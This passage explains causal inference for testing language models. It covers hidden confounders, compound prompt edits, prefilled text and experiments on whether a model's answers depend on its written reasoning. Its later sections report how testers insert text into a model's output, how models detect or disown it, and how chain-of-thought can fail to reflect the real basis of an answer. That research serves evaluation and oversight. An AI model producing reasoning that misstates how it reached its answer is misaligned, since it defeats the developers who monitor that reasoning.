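In the four-machine casino, Forney and colleagues also gave their program the results of the randomised experiment. The averaging equation can't supply the missing figures by itself, but it links them, so a play under one inclination gives the program information about the others. Over 3,000 plays, the program's average regret was 42.23, compared with 65.04 for a program that used inclinations and observations but not the experiment.

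### When an inclination reveals too little

An inclination can depend on hidden causes and still be useless as a guide to them. Forney and Bareinboim (2018), in *Counterfactual Randomization*, give an example with two drugs, A and B, each of which cures 70% of patients in a randomised trial. The chance of recovery depends on the patient's wealth and on whether the patient has asked for a particular drug, and two physicians respond to these factors differently:

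| Patient (each 25% of cases) | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | First physician prescribes | Second physician prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer, no request | 0.70 | 0.90 | A | A |
| Poorer, request | 0.80 | 0.70 | B | A |
| Richer, no request | 0.60 | 0.70 | B | B |
| Richer, request | 0.70 | 0.50 | A | B |

The first physician's patients recover 70% of the time on either drug, as in the trial, so comparing observation with experiment gives her no sign of a hidden common cause. Recording her inclinations doesn't help either. Among the patients for whom she would prescribe A, B cures 90% of one half and 50% of the other, which averages 70%. The same happens among the patients for whom she would prescribe B.

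The second physician can do slightly better by acting against her inclination, which raises the recovery rate among her patients to 72.5%. The first physician's inclination is useless on its own, but if the two physicians compare their intended prescriptions, they can identify each patient's type from the pair of answers. Choosing the better drug for each type then cures 77.5% of patients.

Forney and Bareinboim suggest that physicians in ordinary drug trials also look at each participant's records and say what they would have prescribed. Drugs are still assigned at random. If the recovery rate on a randomly assigned drug differs according to what the physicians would have prescribed, some hidden factor influences both their prescriptions and recovery. As the first physician's results show, finding no difference doesn't rule out such a factor.

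An agent may also be able to obtain a second signal herself. In an example from *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025), a woman wants to stay within her daily limit on a social media platform, which may be exploiting her preferences. Each evening she chooses between her phone and her computer. She keeps to her limit on 65% of days if she follows her inclination, 70% if she randomises, and 75% if she takes her inclination into account. She can reach 80% if she also logs in on a randomly chosen device and sees which advertisements appear before deciding which device to use for the evening. The advertisements depend partly on the same hidden factors, so she can learn something from them that she can't learn from her inclination.

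Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that this is the best possible strategy for a class of problems with this structure. They also point out that, if no case can go through the same process twice, an experimenter can learn how often gamblers who were heading for M1 would win on M2, but never the results of both M1 and M2 for the same gambler on the same turn.

### Private signals in games

Game theorists have studied a similar quantity since the 1970s. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or dare. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

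| | Other player yields | Other player dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only their own part. If the device tells a player to dare, she knows that the other player's instruction is to yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. If it tells her to yield, the other player is equally likely to have either instruction. Assuming that the other player obeys, her expected payoffs are

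Yield: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4

Dare: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5

She should obey in both cases. Aumann calls this arrangement a correlated equilibrium because no player can gain by departing from the device's suggestions as long as the others follow them. Each player gets 5 on average, compared with 14/3, or about 4.67, in the only equilibrium where both randomise independently.

The instruction corresponds to the gambler's inclination, and the device is the hidden common cause of both players' acts. To check for a correlated equilibrium, Aumann compares the payoff of following the instruction with that of every other act, given the same instruction. The gamblers' inclinations would fail this test, because a gambler who feels drawn to one machine does better by playing the other.

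A player who ignores her instruction will see only that the other player yields two thirds of the time. Against this average, yielding and daring are equally good:

Yield: 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3

Dare: 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 0 = 14/3

An experimenter who assigned her act at random and did not record her instruction would get the same two figures. Those figures don't show that the better act depends on the instruction. Yielding is better by 0.5 when the device instructs her to yield, and daring is better by 1 when it instructs her to dare. The device gives the instruction to yield twice as often as the instruction to dare.

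Aumann argues that when a player predicts what the other player will do, she conditions on the information that led to her own choice, in this case the instruction, rather than on the choice itself, which may seem odd. If she disobeys, she still has that information, so her probabilities for the other player's acts stay the same and only her payoffs change.

Committing to a device can also be a player's best choice on average even when she would do better to disobey some of its suggestions. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, describe a weaker condition, coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to commit to a device before they hear its suggestion. A player who declines chooses an act against the other player's average behaviour. In one of their examples, with three acts per player, committing gives an average payoff of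 4 and declining gives at most 8/3, so both players should commit. But a player who heard her suggestion first would sometimes do better to disobey it, for example by taking a payoff of 4 instead of 2.

### Average effects that hide opposite ones

In the greedy casino, moving a gambler from M1 to M2 changes her chance of winning by +0.40, −0.40, −0.20 or +0.20, depending on the situation. These changes average to zero, which is the result a perfectly randomised experiment will give. The experimenter can conclude from it that the choice of machine makes no difference on average, but not that it makes no difference to any individual gambler.

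Lee and Bareinboim give a more extreme example in *Structural Causal Bandits*. A hidden fair coin U determines the act that an agent will perform if left alone, so that X = 1 − U, and the reward is 1 if X and U differ and 0 otherwise. Left alone, the agent always gets the reward. If an experimenter sets X to either value, the agent gets it half of the time. Changing the act would reverse the result in every case, yet the act's average effect is zero. Here the agent should follow her inclination, whereas in the casino she should act against it, and she can't learn which to do from either experiment.

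Eberhardt's triangle and chain raised the same problem for finding arrows in a causal graph, and there too an experimenter could see the effect by recording a hidden variable. When the hidden variable influences what a subject would have done, the subject's inclination can be recorded in its place. A tester who suspects opposite effects can therefore note each subject's natural choice before intervening and report the effect separately for each choice. If a change to a language model's prompt made a behaviour more common in one kind of context and less common in another, a tester who reported only the average over all contexts could miss both effects. A larger sample would not help, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

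## Prompt edits and prefilled text that a model reads as evidence

A common way to test a language model is to change one detail of a prompt, such as a price or a patient's gender, and compare the answers. The tester controls every word, so this is a hard intervention on the text, but it may not be an intervention on what the text describes. Language models learn from text about the world as people found it, where high prices usually go with expensive shops. A model that reads a high price may infer an expensive shop, even if the tester meant to change only the price.

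The coin example shows how large the resulting error can be. A model that has learned to predict X and Y perfectly from records that leave out the coin U will give Y = 1 a probability of 0.74 when a tester types in X = 1 and 0.26 when she types in X = 0, although X has no effect on Y. Choosing the typed value at random doesn't remove the error. A better model wouldn't remove it either, because 0.74 is the correct probability of Y = 1 among records where X = 1, which is what the model learned to predict.

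Nothing went wrong with the tester's intervention on the text. No hidden cause influenced what she typed, and typing 1 instead of 0 really does raise the model's answer by 0.48. Her mistake is to take this for the effect of X on Y. The world and the test have different graphs:

World: X ← U → Y

Test: typed value of X → inferred value of U → answer about Y

U is a common cause in the world, but in the test the typed value affects the answer through U. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change more generally: when a model simulates an experiment, a back-door path in the training data becomes a path that leads out of the treatment.

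### A simulated supermarket

Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of human subjects, for example to predict how customers will respond to a new price. Gui and Toubia (2025) tested this with 40 supermarket products in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They gave each product 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price, and asked GPT-4o-mini (an OpenAI model from 2024) 50 times at each price whether a customer would buy it. For comparison, they recruited 1,000 people representative of the US population, excluded 9 who failed attention checks, and showed each of the others all 40 products at random prices.

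People were less likely to buy the product the more it cost. The simulated customers instead bought most often at middling prices and less often when the product was cheap or expensive. This was still true when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which a model might rarely have seen in its training data.

They also asked the model to fill in details the prompt had left open. When the stated price was higher, the model assumed the customer had paid more last time, a competing product cost more, and the product would take longer to expire. These guesses are reasonable for a real shop, but in an experiment on price all three should stay the same. The guesses could also explain the shape of the curve, since a customer may avoid cheap milk that is about to expire.

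One weakness of the comparison with people is that each respondent saw 40 prices in a row, some of them absurd, while the model saw one price at a time. Like the model, the respondents read about an imaginary shop and could have guessed at reasons for an odd price, but seeing so many prices may have revealed that they were arbitrary. Part of the gap between the two curves may come from this difference, which Gui and Toubia acknowledge.

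### Why adding details helps only partly

A researcher with observational data would try to remove the bias by adjusting for the common causes. The equivalent for a language model is to state those causes in the prompt, so that the model has less to infer. When Gui and Toubia described 500 different customers for each product, with details such as age, income and household, the demand curve became more realistic, but the problem remained.

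Stating the competitor's price caused a new problem. In a test with Coca-Cola, the researchers fixed that price at $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the competitor's price. Psychologists use the term focalism for giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions.

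Adjusting for a variable in human data does not have this side effect, because the researcher does it after people have made their decisions. In a simulation, the added detail is part of what the simulated customer reads. Gui and Toubia measured the trade-off using a survey that had repeated their pricing study and also collected many other facts about its participants. They added these facts to the prompt in 12 stages and recorded the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the simulated and actual probabilities of buying:

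| Facts about the customer in the prompt | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic facts | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| The same, plus two measures of patience | 0.099 |
| The same, plus aversion to risk | 0.141 |
| 25 facts, including financial knowledge and decision style | 0.203 |
| 30 facts, including personality traits | 0.193 |

Adding one well-chosen fact more than halved the error, but adding more undid most of the gain. Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism may be the reason. They added the facts in only one order, so the table can't show whether the later facts were harmful in themselves or there were just too many facts.

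Lin and colleagues developed a way to check whether a simulated person has changed along with the treatment. In one of their experiments, a model played a survey respondent of a given age and sex, read a statement that favoured one answer to a political question, and then answered the question. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked the respondent about matters such as race and citizenship. A statement in a survey cannot change a real person's race, so if the answers differ between the two versions of the statement, the model must be simulating different people. Statisticians call a variable like this a negative control outcome. The size of the difference is the total variation distance:

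TVD = ½ × the sum, over each possible answer z, of |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 2)|

The measure is 0 if the answer distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Lin and colleagues found substantial differences in most of the models they tested, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and models from the open-weight Gemma and Qwen families. In the survey, specifying region, income, education and marital status increased the difference for several models before other facts reduced it. Questions closely tied to the topic were more reliable. As the researchers added facts, the apparent treatment effect also changed at first and then settled, which suggests that part of the original effect came from a change in the simulated population.

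The check can err in both directions. Small samples push the distance above zero even when nothing has changed, and some of the control questions in the survey also asked for political opinions, which a persuasive statement might actually change. The simulated people could also differ in ways that none of the questions measures. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this in an experiment on book recommendations, where some models' answers about demographics hardly differed although the apparent effect kept changing.

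### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that the price happens to be $5 or that someone has set it to $5. The distribution of customer responses is P(Y | X=5) in the first case and P(Y | do(X=5)) in the second. If the two differ, no model, however capable, can predict both correctly from the same words. Adding details to the prompt can make matters worse, because it is then also unclear which of them the experimenter has set.

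Their remedy, which they call unblinding, is to describe the experiment to the model. They tell it that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and does not know about the randomisation, whereas the original prompt told the model that it was a customer. Researchers usually withhold such information from human subjects, who might change their behaviour to suit the researcher. Across a series of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1, unblinding reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%.

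Gui and Toubia then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, meaning that they trained it further, on the answers of their human respondents. They tested it on types of product that they had left out of this training. In some runs they added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which contain no cases of a customer deciding not to buy. The table gives the mean absolute error:

| Fine-tuning data | Prompts used in fine-tuning | Tested with blinded prompts | Tested with unblinded prompts |
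|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey | Blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey | Unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon | Blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon | Unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Fine-tuning on human answers helped much more than unblinding did. Unblinding helped most when the training data were mixed. With blinded prompts throughout, the irrelevant Amazon records raised the error from 0.134 to 0.233, but with unblinded prompts throughout, they raised it only from 0.113 to 0.120.

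Switching from the blinded prompt to the unblinded one is itself a compound treatment, because it tells the model about the randomisation and also changes its role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from the new role. A prompt that made the model an expert without mentioning the experiment would separate the two effects.

### When any edit changes the answer

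Many tests of language models don't simulate people. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a medical model treats men and women differently can swap the patient's gender in a case description and see whether the diagnosis changes. She wants to measure the text's effect on the model, including any effect that comes from what the model infers from gender. But the swap also changes the wording, and models are sensitive to wording.

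Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam in which gender was not clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing a sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%.

Each paraphrase altered about the same proportion of the text as the gender swap it was paired with, because larger edits can reverse more answers. On one medical question in a separate experiment, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text reversed 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% reversed 14%.

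Yang and colleagues used two tests to decide whether the gender swap had a larger effect than the paraphrase. To compare the proportions of changed answers, they resampled the 919 questions with replacement 10,000 times. Gender swaps changed no more answers than paraphrases did in 27.2% of these samples, which gives a p-value of 0.272, so the difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

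The other test also registers changes in the model's confidence that leave its answer the same. For each question i, let d be a measure of how far an edit moves the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. The difference between the two edits is

D_i = d(original, gender swap) − d(original, paraphrase)

and the test statistic is that of a paired t-test:

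t = (mean of D) / (standard deviation of D / √N)

A large positive t would show that gender swaps affect the model more than paraphrases do. The average divergence was 0.101 for gender swaps and 0.096 for paraphrases (p = 0.285). A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, did respond more to gender swaps than to paraphrases. Gender swaps changed 7.4% of its answers and paraphrases changed 6.0% (p = 0.038), and gender swaps also produced a larger divergence (p = 0.016). The difference of 1.4 percentage points in changed answers is still far smaller than the 7.4% that a test without paraphrases would have attributed to gender.

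This is a problem of compound treatments and not, strictly speaking, of common causes. The tester decides which version of the prompt to send, so nothing else influences the patient's stated gender. But her edit changes two things at once, and both can affect the answer:

gender ← edit → wording, with gender → answer ← wording

One could call the edit a common cause of the stated gender and the answer, since it affects the answer through the wording, but the experimenter introduced this cause herself, and randomising which prompts she edits would not remove it. As with total cholesterol, she can also set the variable in several ways. Stating the patient's gender outright may have a different effect from changing only the pronouns.

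In some studies the second change is much larger. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a cultural psychology experiment in which the researchers wrote in Chinese to simulated Chinese subjects and in English to simulated American ones. Any difference in the answers could be due to culture or to language.

### Old results with a new baseline

A paraphrase baseline can change the conclusions of published work. Yang and colleagues re-examined MedPerturb, which had reported that medical advice from language models was sensitive to gender and writing style. It used 100 case descriptions and asked three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four kinds of edit were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language. The combinations of three questions, four edits, two models and five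 measures of change made 120 tests.

Only 5 of the 120 were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved colourful language and the smaller of the two models, and none involved gender. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker baseline, comparing each edit only with the variation from asking the same question repeatedly, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model were significant, but 12 of those 14 had effects no larger than that of a paraphrase.

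Because the method rarely found an effect, the researchers checked whether it was too strict by testing it on a question whose answer should change. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than for paraphrases.

The method also found real gender bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They swapped the gender in each biography and estimated the effect with a regression:

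change in score = β × direction + error

The score is the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse", and the direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. Across 4,472 biographies, β was −0.485 for the larger model and −0.524 for the smaller one, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. For the larger model, changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the odds of "professor" by about 38%. This rarely changed the answer, because the model was usually very confident. The share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases.

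The regression detected a clear effect because it accounted for direction. A paraphrase may raise the score in one biography and lower it in another, so these changes tend to cancel, while a bias shifts the score the same way each time. Sample size also matters. In another dataset, on decisions such as who should get a loan, some demographic changes shifted the log-odds by as much as 1, about twice the effect in the biographies, but with only 70 scenarios, none of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from paraphrases.

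For the same reason, the negative results for medicine do not show that the models ignore gender. The samples were small, and a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning of a medical description, which makes it harder for the effect of a gender swap to exceed the paraphrase baseline. A gender swap and a paraphrase could also change similar numbers of answers for different reasons. The results do show that a changed answer after a gender swap is not enough to establish bias.

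### A model's own choices as evidence

So far the tester has written the text that a model takes as evidence. The model can make the same mistake with text it has written itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and explain it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and what was in the boxes, but the records don't mention what the expert knew. The graph is:

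choice ← location of prize → contents of opened box, with choice → contents

The prize is equally likely to be in either box. If the model watches the expert open box 1, it can work out where the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | choice = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

It therefore predicts correctly that the expert will find the prize:

P(prize found | choice = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Now suppose the model has to imitate the expert without knowing where the prize is. It has seen the expert open each box half of the time, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it will be certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities for the location as they were:

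P(prize found | do(choice = 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The two calculations also differ in what the model can learn if it opens box 1 and finds the frog. A model that treated its choice as an intervention will infer that the prize is in box 2. A model that conditioned on its choice had assigned zero probability to finding the frog there, so it has no consistent way to update.

The dispute over Newcomb's problem hardly arises here, because the model picked a box by a random draw that the location of the prize did not influence. Its choice therefore contains no information about the location. In the greedy casino, by contrast, the gamblers' inclinations depended on the same hidden factors as their chances of winning.

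In a longer game, the error can outweigh the evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator plays one machine and loses. A loss is three times as likely if the machine is not the best, so the odds that this machine is the best, rather than a particular other one, should fall to a third of their previous value. But if the imitator counts its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies these odds by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The odds therefore double, and the imitator becomes more confident that the machine is the best, despite the loss.

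Ortega and colleagues ran three games of 20 plays with each method. When the model conditioned on its own choices, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the games it mostly played a machine that was not the best. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each game.

The same applies to a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and then reads it as part of the text so far. Suppose a user writes the first word of a text, the model writes the second and the user writes the third. The user's words are evidence about what the user knows or wants, θ. The model's word is not, because the model chose it without access to θ. To predict the fourth word, the model should therefore weigh each possible θ by

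P(θ) × P(word 1 | θ) × P(word 3 | θ, words 1 and 2)

An ordinary language model also includes the factor P(word 2 | θ, word 1), as if the user had written word 2 as well. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name an author in a text usually know who it is, so the model treats its own output as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeats the name.

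### When the error disappears

If the model can see the hidden variable, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. In the two-box example, a label showing where the prize is would be enough, because the model's choice would then add no information about the location. The error also disappears if the expert's actions and their results have no hidden common cause. In practice, the error may be too small to matter when other observations make the hidden variable nearly certain, as when a user has explained in detail what they want.

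Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to correct this error through training. The model predicts what the expert will do and then acts on its own prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden variable, gives the right action for that situation, and training corrects the prediction. The model thus learns what experts do after actions an expert did not choose. Recordings of experts cannot supply these corrections because they do not show what happens after the model departs from the expert's actions.

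Douglas and colleagues argue that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind will help, since even a perfect predictor of the expert makes this mistake. Further training on the model's own actions and their results does help, and it needs no expert. They showed this with a small model trained to open a padlock with 15 switches on games by players who knew the code. The correct setting of the last five switches changed every game, so the model could only guess it, but the players in its training data never got it wrong. Training on its own games reduced the gap between its predictions of success and the truth, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the padlock about as often as before, 17% of the time instead of 16%, but it no longer predicted that its guesses would be right.

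They also found a related error in which the hidden variable is the player's skill. In each of a game's three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that begins with a heart wins half of the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. A model that learns from these players and tries to play like a winner will usually start with a heart. It treats a first diamond as the move of a random player who will probably lose, although the model itself would choose two more diamonds.

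Developers of AI assistants routinely train them on their own outputs, which may have reduced both errors unintentionally. Douglas and colleagues tested only small models on artificial games, and it is uncertain how much of the problem remains in large assistants. Some evidence suggests that assistants treat their own text differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which rises with a model's uncertainty about the next word. In models trained as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower when they read their own text than when they read other text. In a model trained only to predict text, it was almost the same for the model's own writing and that of other models. Assistants that recognise their own words could still draw conclusions from them, and Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test whether they do.

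### Prefilled text

Prefilling means writing part of a model's output for it and letting the model continue from there. Testers use it to put a model in situations that it would rarely reach by itself. They might, for instance, write the first steps of a harmful plan in the model's name to see whether it goes on. The tester wants to know what the model would do next with its usual dispositions, which would require it to treat the prefilled words as an intervention. In the training data, however, the start of a text and its continuation have a common cause, namely the author's intentions:

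earlier words ← author's intentions → later words

A model that reads the prefilled words as evidence may infer the intentions that usually produce such words, and continue accordingly. The test would then exaggerate how likely the model is to start such a plan. The model might instead infer that somebody else wrote the words and refuse to go on, even if it would have continued a plan of its own, which would make it look safer than it is.

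Even harmless prefilled text can affect a model's behaviour. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then started its answer with "Haggis is". The model had written these words itself when asked to describe haggis. It was less certain how to continue them after the open-ended request than after the request to describe haggis, and the same happened with seven other topics. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after a prefill is not its natural behaviour.

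In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice text that has been inserted into their output. They asked models for simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option at the start of the model's answer, as a complete earlier answer, or in its reasoning. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its text had been inserted, it said yes in 9% to 35% of these cases, depending on the method, and never when the text was its own.

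Whether the model noticed the inserted text was largely separate from whether it departed from it. When the text was the start of an answer, the model identified it as foreign but still went along with it in 28% of cases, and returned to its usual preference without identifying it in 12%. When the text was a complete earlier answer, these figures were 4% and 28%. A tester who only asks the model whether it noticed can therefore miss many cases where the prefill did not work as intended.

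The problem also affects tests of dangerous behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts in which earlier turns attributed to it described seriously harmful actions. When asked, it said the turns were not its own in 88% of the transcripts. They had no transcripts of this kind that the model had really written, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown its own turns. Some of the apparent recognition in other tests came from accidental clues, since hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to some messages changed how often models disowned them. Models almost never mentioned tampering unless asked about it.

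A model may depart from a prefill because it didn't write the text or because the text opposes its usual preference. A tester can separate these causes by comparing a prefill that argues against the preference with one that argues for it. The model wrote neither, so the second serves as a baseline. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in eight models, and all eight were far more likely to depart from the prefill that opposed their preference. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to recognise that they hadn't written it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Imitating a model's style may therefore keep it from detecting a prefill without making it more likely to continue the text.

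## Changing a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer depends on it

Most current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this chain of thought to see how a model reached its answer and to look for signs of cheating or harmful plans. But a model could settle on an answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to match. The reasoning and the answer would agree because both would come from the same early decision. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, researchers have the model continue from an altered version of its reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

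### Four possible structures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe the process with three variables: the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. The instruction covers the description of the task, any worked examples and the way the prompt phrases the question. The question itself stays the same within each comparison. A language model writes from left to right, so the joint probability is

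P(instruction) × P(reasoning | instruction) × P(answer | instruction, reasoning)

Bao and colleagues distinguish four structures, which differ only in what the answer directly depends on. In a causal chain, it depends only on the reasoning, P(answer | reasoning), and the instruction affects it only through the reasoning. In the common cause structure, it depends directly only on the instruction, P(answer | instruction). In full connection it depends on both, P(answer | instruction, reasoning), and in isolation on neither, P(answer).

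Suppose a tester replaces the reasoning and leaves the instruction alone. The factor for the reasoning drops out, and the answer changes only if its own factor contains the reasoning. Suppose she instead adds a hint at a wrong answer to the instruction, and prefills the reasoning that the model wrote without the hint. The answer now changes only if its factor contains the instruction. This gives a different pair of results for each structure:

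| Structure | Graph | Reasoning replaced | Instruction biased, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | instruction → reasoning → answer | Answer changes | No change |
| Common cause | reasoning ← instruction → answer | No change | Answer changes |
| Full connection | instruction → reasoning → answer, with instruction → answer | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Isolation | instruction → reasoning, with no arrow into the answer | No change | No change |

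In the second experiment, the reasoning has to stay the same. If the model could write new reasoning after reading the hint, the answer might change even in a causal chain, because the hint would affect the reasoning and, through it, the answer. Prefilling the old reasoning prevents this. It also avoids the mistake of the school that compared only pupils who had done their homework, because the tester sets the reasoning instead of selecting cases in which it happened to be the same.

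The reasoning and the answer can still be related under isolation, despite its name. Bao and colleagues note that the question may determine the answer directly in this structure. The question surely also shapes the reasoning, so across different questions it is a common cause of both. The reasoning has no effect on the answer in either the isolation or the common cause structure. They differ only in whether the instruction can affect the answer.

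### Results on arithmetic and logic

Bao and colleagues tested four models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2) on six tasks. Three were mathematical (adding long numbers, multiplying short ones, and solving school word problems from GSM8K), and three used the logic datasets ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA. They damaged the reasoning by replacing its numbers with random digits or, for the logic tasks, negating the last third of its statements. They biased the instruction by adding a phrase such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They also tried supplying correct reasoning and paraphrasing the instruction.

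The table gives the results for GPT-3.5. An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant at the 1% level:

| Task | Usual accuracy | Damaged reasoning (points) | Biased instruction (points) | Inferred structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.2% | −1.8 | −55.4* | Common cause |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | −45.4* | −4.2 | Full connection |
| GSM8K | 74.2% | −72.4* | +0.4 | Causal chain |
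| ProofWriter | 52.0% | −9.3* | −1.7* | Full connection |
| FOLIO | 58.8% | −9.3* | −2.5 | Causal chain |
| LogiQA | 48.0% | −4.0* | −4.7* | Full connection |

Addition is the clearest case of a common cause. Random digits in the working hardly affected GPT-3.5's sums, and correct working did not improve them. But suggesting a wrong answer cut accuracy to 22.8%, and to 19.8% when the model was also given the correct working. Multiplication counts as full connection because suggesting a wrong answer significantly lowered accuracy, by 15.4 points, when Bao and colleagues supplied correct working.

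The models' output without intervention is consistent with this. On addition, GPT-3.5 reached a correct answer in more than 60% of the cases where its reasoning was incorrect, and GPT-4 did so in 74%. On GSM8K, Bao and colleagues found no cases of incorrect reasoning leading to a correct answer in either model. Across all 24 combinations of model and task, they inferred a causal chain in 4, a common cause in 5, full connection in 10 and isolation in 5.

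These labels are uncertain because they depend on which effects reach statistical significance. The bias lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on the 204 FOLIO questions and by 1.7 points on the 600 ProofWriter questions. Only the ProofWriter effect was significant, so only ProofWriter got an arrow from the instruction to the answer. With a larger sample, FOLIO might have been labelled a full connection instead of a causal chain.

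Accuracy is also a coarse measure of changes in the answer, because it stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another. Bao and colleagues tested for significance with McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right, so equal numbers of each look like no effect. As in the greedy casino, an average effect of zero can hide large changes in individual cases.

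The structure also depends on a model's training and prompt. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average effect of the reasoning on GPT-3.5's accuracy from 20.8 to 25.1 points and lowered that of the instruction from 12.2 to 5.9. Bao and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The reasoning had an average effect of 20.4 points in the original model, 17.9 after fine-tuning on instructions, and 13.8 after further training on human preferences. The preference training also reduced the instruction's effect from 15.6 points to 6.6.

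### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models usually produce a long passage of exploratory thinking, then a shorter explanation, then the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the method to such models by treating the thinking as a fourth variable. They altered the thinking, the explanation or the instruction while keeping the other two fixed. Since a model that starts at 90% accuracy can lose more than one that starts at 70%, they divided each drop by the largest drop possible.

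The table compares GPT-4, which has no separate thinking stage, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The figures are percentages of the largest possible drop, and asterisks again mark significance at the 1% level:

| Task | GPT-4, reasoning altered | GPT-4, instruction biased | R1, thinking altered | R1, explanation altered | R1, instruction biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.6 | 17.4* | 0.2 | 72.1* | 1.8* |
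| Multiplication | 95.3* | 1.2 | 0.2 | 34.1* | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| Math500 | – | – | 0.6 | 10.8* | 0.2 |
| ProofWriter | 11.6* | 0.7 | 0.6 | 11.2* | 0.7 |
| FOLIO | 7.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 20.3* | 0.6 |
| LogiQA | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 8.3* | 0 |

By this test, R1 follows a causal chain on five of its six tasks, and GPT-4 on only two. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded for answers that a program can check. They found that the causal structure kept improving during this training, but did not improve in models that learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model's output.

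Fu and colleagues altered R1's thinking while keeping its explanation fixed, and found no significant effect on its answers in any task. This measured only the direct effect of the thinking on the answer. If the thinking determines the explanation and the explanation determines the answer, that direct effect is zero, so the result does not show that the thinking is useless.

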